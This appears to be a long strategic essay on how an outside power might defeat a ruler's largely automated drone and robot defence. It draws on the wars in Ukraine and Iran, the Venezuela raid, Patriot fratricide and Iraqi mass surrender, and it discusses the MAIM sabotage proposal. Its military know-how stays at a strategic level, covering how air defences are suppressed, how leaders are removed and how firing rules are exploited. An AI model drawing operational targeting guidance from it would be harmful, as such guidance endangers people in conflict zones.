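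The commander of Lava's robot battalion says that the operator is turning from a driver into a dispatcher, who should eventually supervise several vehicles. That would save a lot of labour, but a robot that gets stuck on the last 7 per cent of its route delivers nothing if no operator is there to help. Only the defender could scan its roads in peacetime, but craters, wrecks and fresh mines would make those scans less reliable once the fighting started.

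There are currently too few people even for ground robots steered by hand. *UGV is expensive hardware, but compared to human life, it costs pennies*, an interview with the head of a ground robot school in the Third Assault Brigade, reports an eight-month waiting list and a shortage of people able to train operators.

Launching flying drones still takes a lot of human effort near the front. By the end of 2025, some FPV crews were setting out almost a day before their shift began, with a small ground robot carrying their equipment. In Operation Spiderweb, drones took off from containers with nobody beside them, but people had armed the drones, packed the containers and driven them into place. A defender could prepare thousands of such containers before a war, but refilling them during the war would be harder.

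Unloading supply robots is closer to full automation than loading them. The TerMIT robot that Tencore used in its trial already has modules that unload cargo automatically at the end of a route, but the company says nobody has asked for a version that does so when communications fail. Loading is more difficult because the cargo varies and somebody has to choose it, lift it and tie it down. DW, the German broadcaster, watched two men load a Ukrainian supply robot called Dream. Standard crates would make loading easier, as they have in warehouses, and an army without soldiers to feed would have fewer kinds of cargo.

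Repair has the least evidence of automation. Dream had survived two earlier hits, and its commander expected that mechanics could fix it again. Reuters found that workshops have opened along the whole front. A Ukrainian army job advertisement, *Master Technician, UGV Repair*, lists diagnosing faults, checking electronics, power supplies and mechanical parts, and preparing robots for their tasks. Software can help diagnose a fault, but replacing a bent axle in a muddy garage requires versatile manual skill.

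A ruler could replace damaged robots instead of repairing them. If one mission in 50 ended with a broken robot, a force that ran as many missions as Ukraine's did in October would need about 630 new robots a month. That seems affordable for a large industrial state, but it would make the defence more dependent on its factories and the roads from them, which were already the best targets in the attrition models.

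Recovering stuck or damaged robots is partly like driving and partly like repair. One robot could tow another, much as robots already pull trailers, but a person would still have to attach the cable to an overturned machine. Without recovery, broken robots would gradually block the few routes that the others could use.

The evidence suggests that a defence could run for days or weeks on machines that people had prepared in advance. To run for months, it would need general-purpose repair and loading robots, which neither army has used in the war. A ruler might reasonably settle for a few hundred loyal mechanics, who would be much easier to watch and pay than an army. The defence would then not be fully automated, and the intervener could try to frighten, bribe or kill the mechanics, but they would be far from the front.

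### Radio, satellites, fibre and onboard guidance

A jammer drowns out the radio signals between an FPV drone and its pilot with noise on the same frequencies. The drone can also lose its link when it flies behind a hill or drops close to the ground, as it often does just before reaching its target.

The resulting losses are heavy. A Ukrainian battalion commander said in May 2025 that it took eight to ten sorties to film one successful hit, because drones lost contact, fell or were shot down (Ukrinform's *Andrii ‘Old Man’ Mishchenko, CODE 9.2 Assault Battalion Commander*). That is a success rate of 10 to 12.5 per cent, or slightly more if some hits went unfilmed. Watling and his RUSI colleague Nick Reynolds estimated earlier that year that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Both estimates can be right, because a drone can reach its target and still fail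 to damage it.

Fibre-optic control was the first widespread answer to jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, which carries video and commands. Jammers have no effect on the link, and the enemy cannot find the drone by listening for its radio signal. But the spool adds weight and limits the range, and the cable can snag or break. Fibre also does not reduce the number of pilots needed, so for an automated defence it would mainly be useful as a secure connection between a drone and a computer in a bunker.

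Onboard guidance removes the need for a link during at least part of the flight. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a target and the drone tracks it by camera for the last few hundred metres. More advanced drones also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images, and some choose their own targets. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, that is five times as many hits per drone, so Ukraine's 12,000 drones a day would score as many hits as 60,000 without autonomous guidance.

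A fivefold improvement is probably too optimistic as an average. Nobody has published a controlled comparison, and units are likely to use guided drones where they expect them to work, for instance against a vehicle in the open. The commander who told Watling later in 2025 that his pilots preferred to keep control themselves would hardly have said so if the software had been five times as good in every situation. The technology has since improved, but there are no comparable success rates for 2026.

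Jamming is becoming less useful as drones begin to guide themselves. In early November 2026, Defense Express reported that Ukraine had created an electronic warfare shield over Kyiv against remotely controlled Shaheds. A month later, Russia hit the city with drones that guided themselves. An intervener that relied on jamming could face the same change with little warning, because a defender could install new software on its drones without any change visible to satellites.

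Autonomy has drawbacks for the defender, though. Drones that cannot communicate may all attack the same lorry, like the randomly assigned interceptors in the salvo example. If one hits a decoy, the others do not find out. The ruler also cannot call them back, which matters if he wants to negotiate a ceasefire or avoid hitting his own forces. Smoke, fog and camouflage can still defeat their cameras. A sensible designer would have the drones use communication links when these worked and continue alone when they failed, so jamming would make the defence less efficient without stopping it.

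Satellite links may belong to someone else, who can restrict them. Ground robots often use Starlink because hills and buildings block ordinary radio, though Militarnyi notes that the AI in the Lava trial reduced the need for a continuous connection. Restrictions on Starlink and Starshield harmed both armies in 2026. A ruler who expected to fight the United States or its allies would be foolish to depend on an American company. Russia is trying to build an alternative to Starlink, and Britain has sanctioned five companies involved, according to a Militarnyi headline from December. A smaller state would probably have to rent capacity from China or use relays on the ground and in the air.

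### What would keep working without data centres or electricity

An AI-run army would do its computing in several kinds of location, so an intervener would have no single computing centre to destroy. Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's self-targeting V2U drone carried a commercial Nvidia computer module about the size of a playing card. Destroying every data centre in Russia would not stop a V2U that had already taken off.

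Large data centres matter most for training AI, which can take thousands of chips weeks or months. Using a trained model takes far less computing power. Even a large language model can run on a single server with eight powerful chips, which draws about 10 kilowatts and would fit in a lorry. The table gives a rough assessment of what would happen to each function of an automated defence, based on where its computing would most likely be done.

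| Function | Likely location of the computing | After losing data centres | After losing the power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and final guidance | On the drone or robot | Continues | Continues while batteries can be charged |
| Firing at approaching aircraft | At the radar or launcher | Continues with a more local picture | Continues while generators have fuel |
| Sharing targets within a sector | Command post or nearby vehicles | Mostly continues | Continues with generators |
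| Combining intelligence for the whole country | Data centres | Stops or becomes much slower | Depends on backup power |
| Planning supply and repairs | Data centres or local servers | Falls back on simpler plans | Depends on backup power |
| Training new AI models | Data centres | Stops, except for small models | Stops at most sites |
| Making drones and ammunition | Factories | Mostly continues | Stops at most sites |

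Losing the data centres would therefore first worsen the defender's coordination, which might give an intervener an opportunity during a strike or a raid on the ruler. A second effect would build up over weeks, as the intervener changed its camouflage, decoys and tactics and the defender struggled to retrain its software. This second effect is easy to overestimate, because the vision models that guide drones are small enough to retrain on a few ordinary computers.

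The defender could also keep its main computers abroad. In February 2023 Ukraine's government authorised hosting Delta's cloud components outside the country, where Russia could not hit them with missiles without attacking another state. A ruler with a powerful patron could do the same, though an isolated one might find few governments willing to help. The defender's forces would then depend on the cables and satellites linking them to the foreign servers.

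Iran's attacks in the Gulf in March 2026 confirmed that drones can put large data centres out of action. Amazon's cloud division said that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Commercial data centres are vulnerable because they are large, unarmoured and in known locations. The attacks disrupted civilian services, but they are weak evidence of what would happen to an army, particularly one that had expected such an attack and put its servers underground.

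Electricity is a weaker point for large AI data centres than for drones, which take little power to charge. A typical FPV battery stores about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, so charging 12,000 a day would take 2,400 kilowatt-hours, or an average of 100 kilowatts. If each of the 1,000 daily ground robot missions used another 5 kilowatt-hours, the total would rise to about 310 kilowatts, which a few lorry-mounted diesel generators could supply. A large AI data centre can use several hundred times as much.

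Factories are harder to run on generators, since making batteries, motors and explosives takes a lot of power, often without interruption. Ukraine has still greatly increased its drone production, although Russia has attacked its power grid every winter since 2022. But Ukraine had foreign equipment and electricity imports, which an isolated dictatorship might lack. On this evidence, an intervener that cut off the power should expect production to fall over weeks or months. Machines already in the field would keep operating, and civilians would suffer well before the drone force weakened.

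### Schneider's paradox

Jacquelyn Schneider, an American political scientist, developed the most relevant theory of this dependence in *The capability/vulnerability paradox and military revolutions* (2019). Digital technology makes an army more effective, so the army comes to rely on it. This reliance gives an enemy more to gain from attacking the technology, especially at the start of a war, before the army can use its advantage. Each side may therefore have a reason to strike first. The danger is greatest when an army depends heavily on a capability that is easy to disrupt.

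An automated defence would be an extreme case of dependence. A human battalion that loses its network can still fight, though less well, using paper maps, messengers and its officers' judgement, but a battalion of robots can't fight at all without working software. Schneider's argument therefore suggests that a ruler would worry about a disabling first strike and might allow the machines to fire early, which would add to the risk of escalation that RAND found in its wargame with autonomous forces.

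But her theory requires vulnerability as well as dependence, and a ruler can reduce the vulnerability even if the dependence remains. He can put the computing on the weapons, keep spare servers in different places and store software offline. These measures would make his army less efficient and harder to control. Giving each machine more freedom to act alone leaves an intervener less to disable in a single strike, but it also makes it harder for the ruler to stop his own army.

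Russia tried a first strike of this kind against Ukraine. An hour before the invasion on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's armed forces partly relied on. Western governments attributed the attack to Russia. Ukraine began receiving Starlink terminals within days, its people had other ways to communicate in the meantime, and its army kept fighting. The attack fits the theory's prediction about incentives, but it did not bring the decisive advantage that would make such a strike worth starting a war for. A similar attack might do much more harm to an automated defence with only one network, and very little to one with several.

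The intervener is vulnerable too, because its aircraft need satellites, data links and software, and it would probably use AI to pick out real targets among thousands of decoys. A defender with long-range drones could attack its ground stations and airbases first. Troops who still knew how to fight without their networks would give the intervener an advantage, one of the few that human forces would have over machines.

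### Threatening sabotage before the defence exists

Other states could try to prevent a ruler from building an automated defence instead of fighting one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a related argument. It holds that if one state tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than accept the threat to their own survival. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

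The argument is that rivals would have strong reasons to stop a state from developing far superhuman AI, because that state could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it and endanger everybody. Rivals would also be able to intervene, because spies can follow AI developers' work and large data centres are hard to hide or protect. They could respond with anything from espionage and covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. If every government understands this, none should expect to win a race for dominance, so each should hold back. Hendrycks and his co-writers recommend that states make the escalation ladder clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and improve transparency, so that an attack would be less likely and less deadly if it came.

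Critics doubt that governments could tell when a project had become dangerous enough to act against. A data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one training a harmless model, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Progress may also come from better algorithms that require no new buildings. Governments could start a war over a project that was never a threat if they acted too early, and acting too late would be useless. Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence does not require certainty, because a government may hold back if its rivals might be suspicious enough to act.

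Another objection is that sabotage may only cause a delay. The target can rebuild, spread its computing over many sites, move it underground, or copy a finished model onto a few disks. Nuclear deterrence works partly because no defence can prevent the destruction of cities, whereas a state might reasonably hope to protect a data centre. Physical attacks on a nuclear-armed state would also be extremely dangerous, so China and the United States might not believe each other's threats. Threats against a small state without nuclear weapons would be more believable, but such a state is less likely to be leading in AI.

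The most serious difficulty with applying the proposal to an automated defence is that it targets a different kind of AI from the kind such a defence needs. A ruler who wanted a robot army would not need to win a race to superintelligence. AI at roughly today's level would be enough for much of it, and he could buy or copy the software. His bottleneck would be producing drones, batteries and repair robots, which he could do in ordinary-looking factories, many of which would also make civilian goods. A threat to sabotage data centres would not stop this production, and a threat to bomb every suspicious factory would be hard to distinguish from a threat of war.

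Other states might have more influence while a ruler still relies on foreign chips, satellites and engineers, because they can slow him down by withholding these without crossing his border. Once he has built up stocks and his own production, they would have to destroy those instead. To act before then, they would have to recognise early what he was doing, which could be hard because a half-automated army would look very much like the ones their own generals were trying to acquire.

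## Air campaigns against defended states, 2022 to 2026

If threats and sabotage failed to prevent an automated defence, an intervener would probably begin its attack from the air, whichever of the three aims it had. Three large air campaigns and one raid have recently tested modern air defences. Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran from February 2026. In the raid, eight weeks before that last campaign began, American forces seized Venezuela's president. People operated the defences in all four cases, so what each case shows about an automated defence depends on how much the operators affected the result.

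Attackers usually want air superiority. Task & Purpose's *What the Iran war is teaching the US about air superiority* reports that the US Air Force defines this as enough control of the air to operate at a given time and place without prohibitive interference. The definition allows for some losses, and for control at 30,000 feet but not at 3,000.

An attacker needs to suppress air defences by jamming, deceiving or striking them so that its aircraft can operate. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on a radar's transmissions. If the crew switch the radar off, the missile may miss, but they can't use the radar to track aircraft until they switch it on again. Destroying the launcher is harder, because another aircraft usually has to find it while its radar is off and bomb it before it drives away.

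### Russia over Ukraine in 2022

Russia suppressed Ukraine's air defences for about a week but destroyed few of them. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* compares the first two weeks of the invasion with Israel's 12-day campaign over Iran. Russian aircraft flew about 140 sorties a day, and Russia fired more than 200 short-range ballistic missiles in the first week. Within a few days it had struck over 75 per cent of Ukraine's air defence sites, but many of them were empty. After American warnings, Ukraine had moved most of its mobile launchers in the last hours before the attack, which saved about 90 per cent of them. Other equipment had left the sites years earlier, but Russia had not updated its target lists.

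The strikes still gave Russia an opening. It landed a force from 34 helicopters at Hostomel airport near Kyiv, and its jets flew up to 300 kilometres into Ukraine, while Ukrainian fighter pilots covered for the disrupted missile units. But Russian planners chose targets only once every 24 hours, and they seem to have assumed that every strike had worked. Russian aircraft mostly attacked alone, and few carried both a weapon to suppress a radar and a weapon to destroy it. Russian jamming also disrupted Russian ground troops' radios so badly that Russia had to cut it back. By the ninth day Ukraine had partly rebuilt its air defence network, and by early April Russian aircraft had more or less stopped trying to enter Ukrainian airspace.

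Ukraine also broke up the units that operated the Buk, a medium-range missile system, and sent the launchers out singly to switch on, fire and leave. Russian pilots who flew low to avoid them came within range of soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles. A Buk launcher can work this way because it carries its own targeting radar. Many other launchers, including Taiwan's medium- and long-range ones, lack one. The crews also needed the confidence to act without orders, which CSIS thinks only realistic training can build.

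Automation would probably strengthen this kind of dispersal. A launcher without a crew could move every few hours throughout the year, without waiting for a foreign warning, and its ruler would not have to trust soldiers with so much independence. It would still leave tracks and burn fuel, and it would still break down, so the shortage of repair robots would limit how often it could move. CSIS also suspects that launchers operating alone might have failed against larger, mixed formations like Israel's, so an automated defence could not count on saving 90 per cent of its launchers.

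Faster decisions would help both sides. Russia's 24-hour planning cycle gave Ukrainian crews plenty of time to leave. An intervener that could find and hit a launcher within ten minutes would leave a human crew very little time, but an automated launcher that started driving as soon as it fired might still escape.

### Israel over Iran in June 2025

Israel also opened its campaign against Iran, on 13 June 2025, with strikes on air defences. It hit 100 targets in nearly 200 sorties in the first 24 hours and announced air superiority on the fourth day, although Tehran is nearly 1,000 miles from the nearest Israeli airbase. Israel lost no crewed aircraft in the campaign, and one of its F-16 navigators claimed that Iran had not fired a single surface-to-air missile.

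Iran was a much easier opponent than Ukraine. Its combat aircraft dated from before the 1979 revolution, and its Iranian, Soviet and Russian missile systems worked together poorly. Israeli pilots had also trained since 2007 against the S-300, Iran's best air defence system. In November 2024, Israeli intelligence and air force officers began compiling a joint list of people and equipment to hit, and they tracked those targets until the attack. In some strike packages, an F-35 seems to have flown in front to find targets for F-15s or F-16s carrying glide bombs and missiles.

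Agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, struck Iran's air defences at short range from hidden bases inside the country, using drones and missiles they had smuggled in. A long-range launcher can fire at an attacking jet, but it cannot defend itself against a swarm of drones that takes off nearby. Israel also killed the leaders of the aerospace force of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite branch of Iran's armed forces. CSIS thinks this probably paralysed the air defences by removing the people who were supposed to make the decisions.

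Automation would make infiltration harder in one respect, because an army of machines has fewer officers to bribe or follow home and fewer drivers who know where the launchers are. But Mossad also needed roads, lorries and buildings, which a country with an automated defence would still have. CSIS expects AI to reduce the number of people needed for a drone attack of this kind, which would make the preparations harder to detect. It therefore recommends protecting each site against small drones as well as looking for agents. Infiltrators might also have more to gain, because a technician who could alter the software of every launcher would be more useful to an intervener than any single Iranian officer was to Israel.

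Deception worked mainly on Iran's leaders. According to the Hudson Institute's *How Israel's Operation Rising Lion Dismantled Iran from Within*, they thought Israel's intelligence services were overstretched, treated earlier assassinations as isolated cases, and took President Donald Trump's 60-day ultimatum for a political signal. An automated defence could stay equally alert during negotiations, but someone has to decide how alert it should be. Radars that search all the time reveal their positions, and launchers that are always free to fire endanger airliners, so a ruler who believed that talks were going well might relax the settings just before an attack. Decoys could also fool the machines, probably all of them at once if they ran the same software.

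### Forty days over Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran, under the names Epic Fury and Roaring Lion. *La fureur tombée du ciel* (Noël and Tenenbaum 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, counts nearly 19,000 sorties and some 24,000 targets struck in the 40 days before the ceasefire of 8 April. This was about 475 sorties a day, more than three times Russia's rate in 2022. The study describes the campaign as the first real test since 1945 of whether air power alone can topple a major regional government. There was no ground invasion, and no credible armed opposition inside Iran took advantage of the campaign.

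The conditions were about as favourable as an intervener could hope for. Israeli attacks in October 2024 and June 2025 had already damaged Iran's air defences, and Mossad had penetrated its security services. The Cipher Brief's *Iran Exposed a New Reality for U.S. Air Power* describes a campaign in three phases. Cyber, space and electronic attacks first blinded and misled the defences. Stealth aircraft and long-range missiles then destroyed radars and launchers, and bombers followed with guided bombs. The attackers gained air superiority in four days, but this took a very large effort against a defence that was modest by Russian or Chinese standards.

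The coalition's plan to change the regime relied on decapitation, which meant killing or capturing leaders to paralyse a state or its forces. American intelligence had located Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at a meeting in his compound, and Israel killed him and several others there in the opening strikes (Hadley, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Early Lessons of Epic Fury*). The commander of the IRGC also died. The government survived, and within days Iran was firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and energy facilities in the Gulf.

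Iran had prepared for this with what its planners called "mosaic defence". IRGC strategists formalised the idea in 2005, according to *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026). Each of the 31 provinces has its own IRGC headquarters and chain of command, and its commander can make decisions if he loses contact with Tehran (RFE/RL, *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 1 March that military units were acting on general instructions given in advance.

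Killing commanders seemed to achieve more in 2025 than in 2026, perhaps because air defence depends more on central command than missile attacks do. To defend a country's airspace, someone has to combine reports from many radars and decide who shoots at what, and Iran had centralised that job. A provincial unit with missiles and the coordinates of an American base needs much less help to attack it.

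The drawback was a loss of control. Araghchi blamed autonomous units that nobody could reach directly for strikes on Oman, which had not been an intended target (The Soufan Center, 2026). Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian missile near its border, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against one of its airports. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that dispersed units would be harder to find but less effective because they could not mass their fire, and that the less experienced ones would become confused.

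An automated defence could take mosaic defence further. Its software would amount to general instructions given in advance, which every unit would follow equally well, without the loss of morale that a ruler's death can cause among soldiers. Decapitation would therefore probably do even less to stop the fighting than it did in Iran. The main exception would be a ruler who distrusted his technicians and required the machines to get fresh authorisation from him every day. This could protect him from his subordinates, but killing him could then shut down the whole force.

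### Losses, bases and stocks

Noël and Tenenbaum found that the attackers never gained full control of the air. They describe a conditional superiority that depended on constantly suppressing Iran's remaining defences and held only at certain altitudes. Short-range and heat-seeking missiles kept low altitudes dangerous.

American losses support this. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 aircraft lost or damaged between 28 February and early October. The total had been 42 in May, and it may change again, because the researchers work from public sources and cannot see classified damage assessments, as Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) points out. Of the 81, 49 were drones, including 45 MQ-9 Reapers. The other 32 had crews, and their losses break down like this:

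| Cause | Crewed aircraft destroyed | Crewed aircraft damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian fire in flight | 3 | 2 |
| Iranian strikes on bases | 0 | 15 |
| Friendly fire | 3 | 0 |
| Destroyed by American forces during a rescue | 6 | 0 |
| Accidents | 2 | 1 |

(One of the two aircraft damaged in flight was a rescue helicopter, and Iranian fire is only the probable cause.)

The loss rate for crewed aircraft was low. According to Hadley and colleagues, American forces had made about 10,000 combat flights by 23 March, and Iranian fire had damaged an F-35 but had not yet brought down a crewed aircraft. Reapers were lost at a much higher rate. They are large and slow, and their losses fit what Calcara and colleagues found about big drones in earlier wars. They also spared pilots from flying the same missions, so the United States may have considered the losses acceptable.

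Losing one crewed aircraft can also lead to further losses during the rescue. When Iran shot down an F-15E on 3 April, the United States rescued the pilot quickly but needed two days to recover the weapons officer. During the search, it lost an A-10 attack jet to enemy fire and destroyed four of its own small helicopters and two of its own transport aircraft that had become stuck in Iran (Bickerton (2026), in *US F-16 crashes near Iran*). An automated defence would avoid such losses because it would have no crews to rescue.

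Iran hit three times as many crewed aircraft on the ground as in the air. By the start of April it had struck at least seven American bases in five Gulf countries. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) describes attacks on radars, satellite terminals, refuelling tankers and an E-3 surveillance and command aircraft. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Scanlon that the choice of targets showed that Iran understood what American air power depends on. Better habits would have prevented some of the damage. Mark Cancian of CSIS told Task & Purpose that aircraft had sat in the open, wingtip to wingtip, in the same places they had used for decades. In his wargames about Taiwan, 90 per cent of American aircraft losses happened on the ground.

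US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Iranian launches had fallen by more than 90 per cent by late March. Iran may have been saving weapons as well as losing them, because a strike on a base in Jordan in September lightly damaged eight F-15s and severely damaged an A-10. An automated defence should be at least as good at this kind of attack, since a parked aircraft at a known location is among the easiest targets for a drone that flies itself. An intervener would need hardened shelters or more distant bases, and aircraft flying from farther away can make fewer sorties.

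Munitions may be the harder limit. Noël and Tenenbaum conclude that production and stocks now matter as much as aircraft quality, because each side has to outlast the other's salvoes. They estimate that European stocks are 10 to 100 times smaller than what the campaign used in 40 days, and European air forces could not make up the shortfall even by pooling everything they have. An intervention on this scale would therefore need the United States for some time to come.

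Destroying air defences early saves scarce weapons. At the start of the war, B-52 bombers fired long-range missiles, but by late March they were dropping cheaper satellite-guided bombs from closer in. If an automated defence kept replacing its launchers, the intervener could not switch to these bombs and would use up its best missiles sooner. But automation alone does not give the defender more missiles, so the defender could still run out first.

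### Disagreement over the result

Noël and Tenenbaum assess each of the campaign's objectives separately. The campaign failed to change the regime or break up Iran's network of allied militias. The attacks on the nuclear programme and the ballistic missiles succeeded in part, but 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for or out of reach. The attackers destroyed most of Iran's navy but did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and which Iran had closed to most shipping. A month after the ceasefire, oil cost more than $100 a barrel, up from $70 before the war.

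In July, Maximilian Bremer, a retired US Air Force colonel, and Grieco argued in Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* that there were two air wars. The United States won a war of destruction above about 20,000 feet, where it could bomb what it liked, while Iran won a war of disruption below that height, where cheap drones and missiles made the strait too dangerous for tankers. On this view, more bombing would not have helped. A drone launched from the Iranian coast can reach a tanker in minutes, so protecting ships would have required aircraft and air defences close by, but the threat to the Gulf bases had pushed American forces farther away.

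Other observers were more impressed. John Jumper, a former chief of staff of the US Air Force, told Hadley and colleagues that the war showed the service at its best, and the retired general David Deptula said that modern forces had "fundamentally changed the cost calculus" of entering defended airspace. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* went further, saying that the United States had air supremacy. All of them were writing or speaking during the bombing, mostly about whether aircraft could reach their targets. They were largely right about that, at least for crewed aircraft flying high. Bremer and Grieco had seen how the war developed, and they asked whether reaching the targets had produced the political result.

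Jumper's measure is more useful for an intervener that only wants to destroy a few factories. Bremer and Grieco's argument also depends partly on geography, since few rulers control a strait that the world economy relies on. But any ruler with long-range drones could attack his neighbours' bases and ports, and those neighbours might then refuse to host the intervener.

The intervener was still fighting Iran in early December 2026, nine months after killing its ruler. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, but talks stalled and they continued to exchange strikes, though much less intensely than in March (ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026)). The United States had been blockading Iranian ports since July, after an earlier blockade from April to June. Reuters reported on 6 December that an American aircraft had apparently shot down an American F-16 by mistake two days earlier, after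 Iran launched drones and missiles towards merchant ships and American forces near the strait (Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Removing the leader worked much better in Venezuela. Early on 3 January 2026, American special forces flew into Caracas by helicopter, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife at a military compound, and took them to New York for trial. More than 150 aircraft supported the raid, according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They bombed and jammed air defences while parts of the city lost power. Venezuelan fire hit one helicopter, which kept flying, and no American died. Cuba said the raid killed 32 of its citizens, who were serving in Venezuela's security forces or guarding Maduro.

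Several things made the raid possible. The Americans had studied Maduro's movements for months, reportedly with help from a source inside his government, and knew where he was. Caracas is close to the sea, where an American fleet was already waiting. Venezuela owned Russian S-300 and Buk missiles, but much of its equipment was reportedly in poor repair, and its forces had little time to react. The raiders also needed only a short time on the ground.

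Most importantly, the United States did not try to replace Venezuela's government. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, the army accepted her, and she negotiated with Washington under the threat of further attacks. The raid changed who ruled and how the government behaved towards the United States, but left the institutions in place. In Iran the attackers wanted the whole regime to fall, and the surviving officials had far less reason to cooperate. Noël and Tenenbaum think the apparent success in Venezuela contributed to the overconfidence behind the Iranian campaign.

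An automated defence would make each step of such a raid harder. Helicopters flying low over a city are slow targets, and interceptor drones on rooftops could attack them without waiting for an officer to respond. Cutting the city's power would do little to drones with charged batteries. The ruler would need fewer guards and aides who might betray him, although he would still need some people around him, and one informant may be enough. After his capture, a deputy like Rodríguez could make the machines stand down only if they accepted her orders. If the ruler had kept the codes to himself, nobody left in the country could switch the machines off, and the raiders might have to fight their way out, although they could try to bargain with him for the codes.

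### How an air defence system decides to fire

Automated air defences already make most of the decisions that lead to a shot. A radar detects an object, and software combines successive detections into a track showing its speed, height and direction. The system compares the track with stored descriptions of aircraft and missiles. It also sends a coded radio signal, called identification friend or foe (IFF), to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply with the correct code. Then it ranks the threats and assigns a weapon to each. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land and normally does not fire at it if it is heading for open ground. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve the shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

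During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles. On 23 March, a battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile. The crew, with about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. British investigators concluded that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The next day, an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked on to him, fired at it and hit a Patriot battery. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

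The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It also pointed out that real targets were rare. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Even if the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, there would be about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

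People make the same kind of mistake. A Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down the three American F-15Es that the Congressional Research Service lists as friendly-fire losses. If the preliminary finding about the F-16 in December is correct, friendly fire has now destroyed more crewed American aircraft in this war than Iran has shot down. In January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew near Tehran mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

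A ruler with an automated defence could accept false alarms more easily than the Americans could in 2003. If he sent up 12,000 drones a day and his air defences wrongly shot down one in 10,000, he would lose about one drone a day and no pilots. He could close his airspace to everyone else and let the machines fire at anything that failed to identify itself. They could then respond at full speed, without the hesitation that let attackers through in Caracas. The risk would fall mostly on airliners that strayed off course and on neighbouring countries.

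A simple firing rule is also easier to exploit. An intervener that stole the identification codes could make its aircraft pass as friendly. Without the codes, it could still send cheap decoys that didn't respond to identification requests, and the launchers would waste missiles on them until somebody noticed and changed the rule.

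## How past interventions defeated armies, and what automation would change

Interveners have often beaten large armies without destroying them, because the soldiers stopped fighting. Robots would not desert or surrender, so an intervener would lose an advantage that made some of the best-known victories so easy. It could still hope that the ruler would give in, or that a single fault would stop all the machines at once.

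### Armies that gave up

In January 1991 a coalition led by the United States went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. It bombed for 38 days and then attacked on the ground for 100 hours. In *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars, 1941-1991*, a RAND study, Stephen Hosmer used prisoners' testimony to estimate that Iraq had at most 400,000 troops in the area. At least 160,000 of them deserted before the ground attack began, and another 85,251 surrendered during it. About 10,000 died, so nearly 25 Iraqi soldiers deserted or surrendered for every one killed.

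Most of the equipment went unused too. Crews tried to resist with fewer than a fifth of the 2,665 tanks in Iraq's heavy divisions. Inspectors later examined 163 abandoned or wrecked tanks and found that 78 had never been hit. Crews had learned during the bombing that aircraft targeted vehicles, so they stayed away from their own.

The collapse was even more complete when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003. According to Hosmer's later study for RAND, Iraq had more than 350,000 defenders, and the coalition captured only about 7,000 because nearly all the other survivors went home. No organised Iraqi unit remained when the main fighting ended. The Al-Nida Division, supposedly the best in the elite Republican Guard, shrank from 13,000 soldiers to fewer than 1,000 without meeting American ground troops. American forces captured Baghdad in under three weeks and had 109 people killed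 in action by the end of April.

One air defence commander in Baghdad moved his missiles several times a day to save them from bombing, but almost all the soldiers who operated them left. An automated launcher could have kept moving and firing. The fiercest resistance came from foreign volunteers and from lightly armed militiamen, many of whom expected to fall with Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein. An automated defence would combine their persistence with the regular army's heavy weapons.

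Hosmer's 1996 study compared five periods of fighting to find out what makes soldiers give up in large numbers:

| Forces and period | Sustained, effective attack | Serious food shortage | Ground offensive to exploit low morale | Mass surrender or desertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean, Sept–Dec 1950 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese in Korea, Apr–June 1951 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| North Korean and Chinese, Dec 1951 – July 1953 | No | No | No | No |
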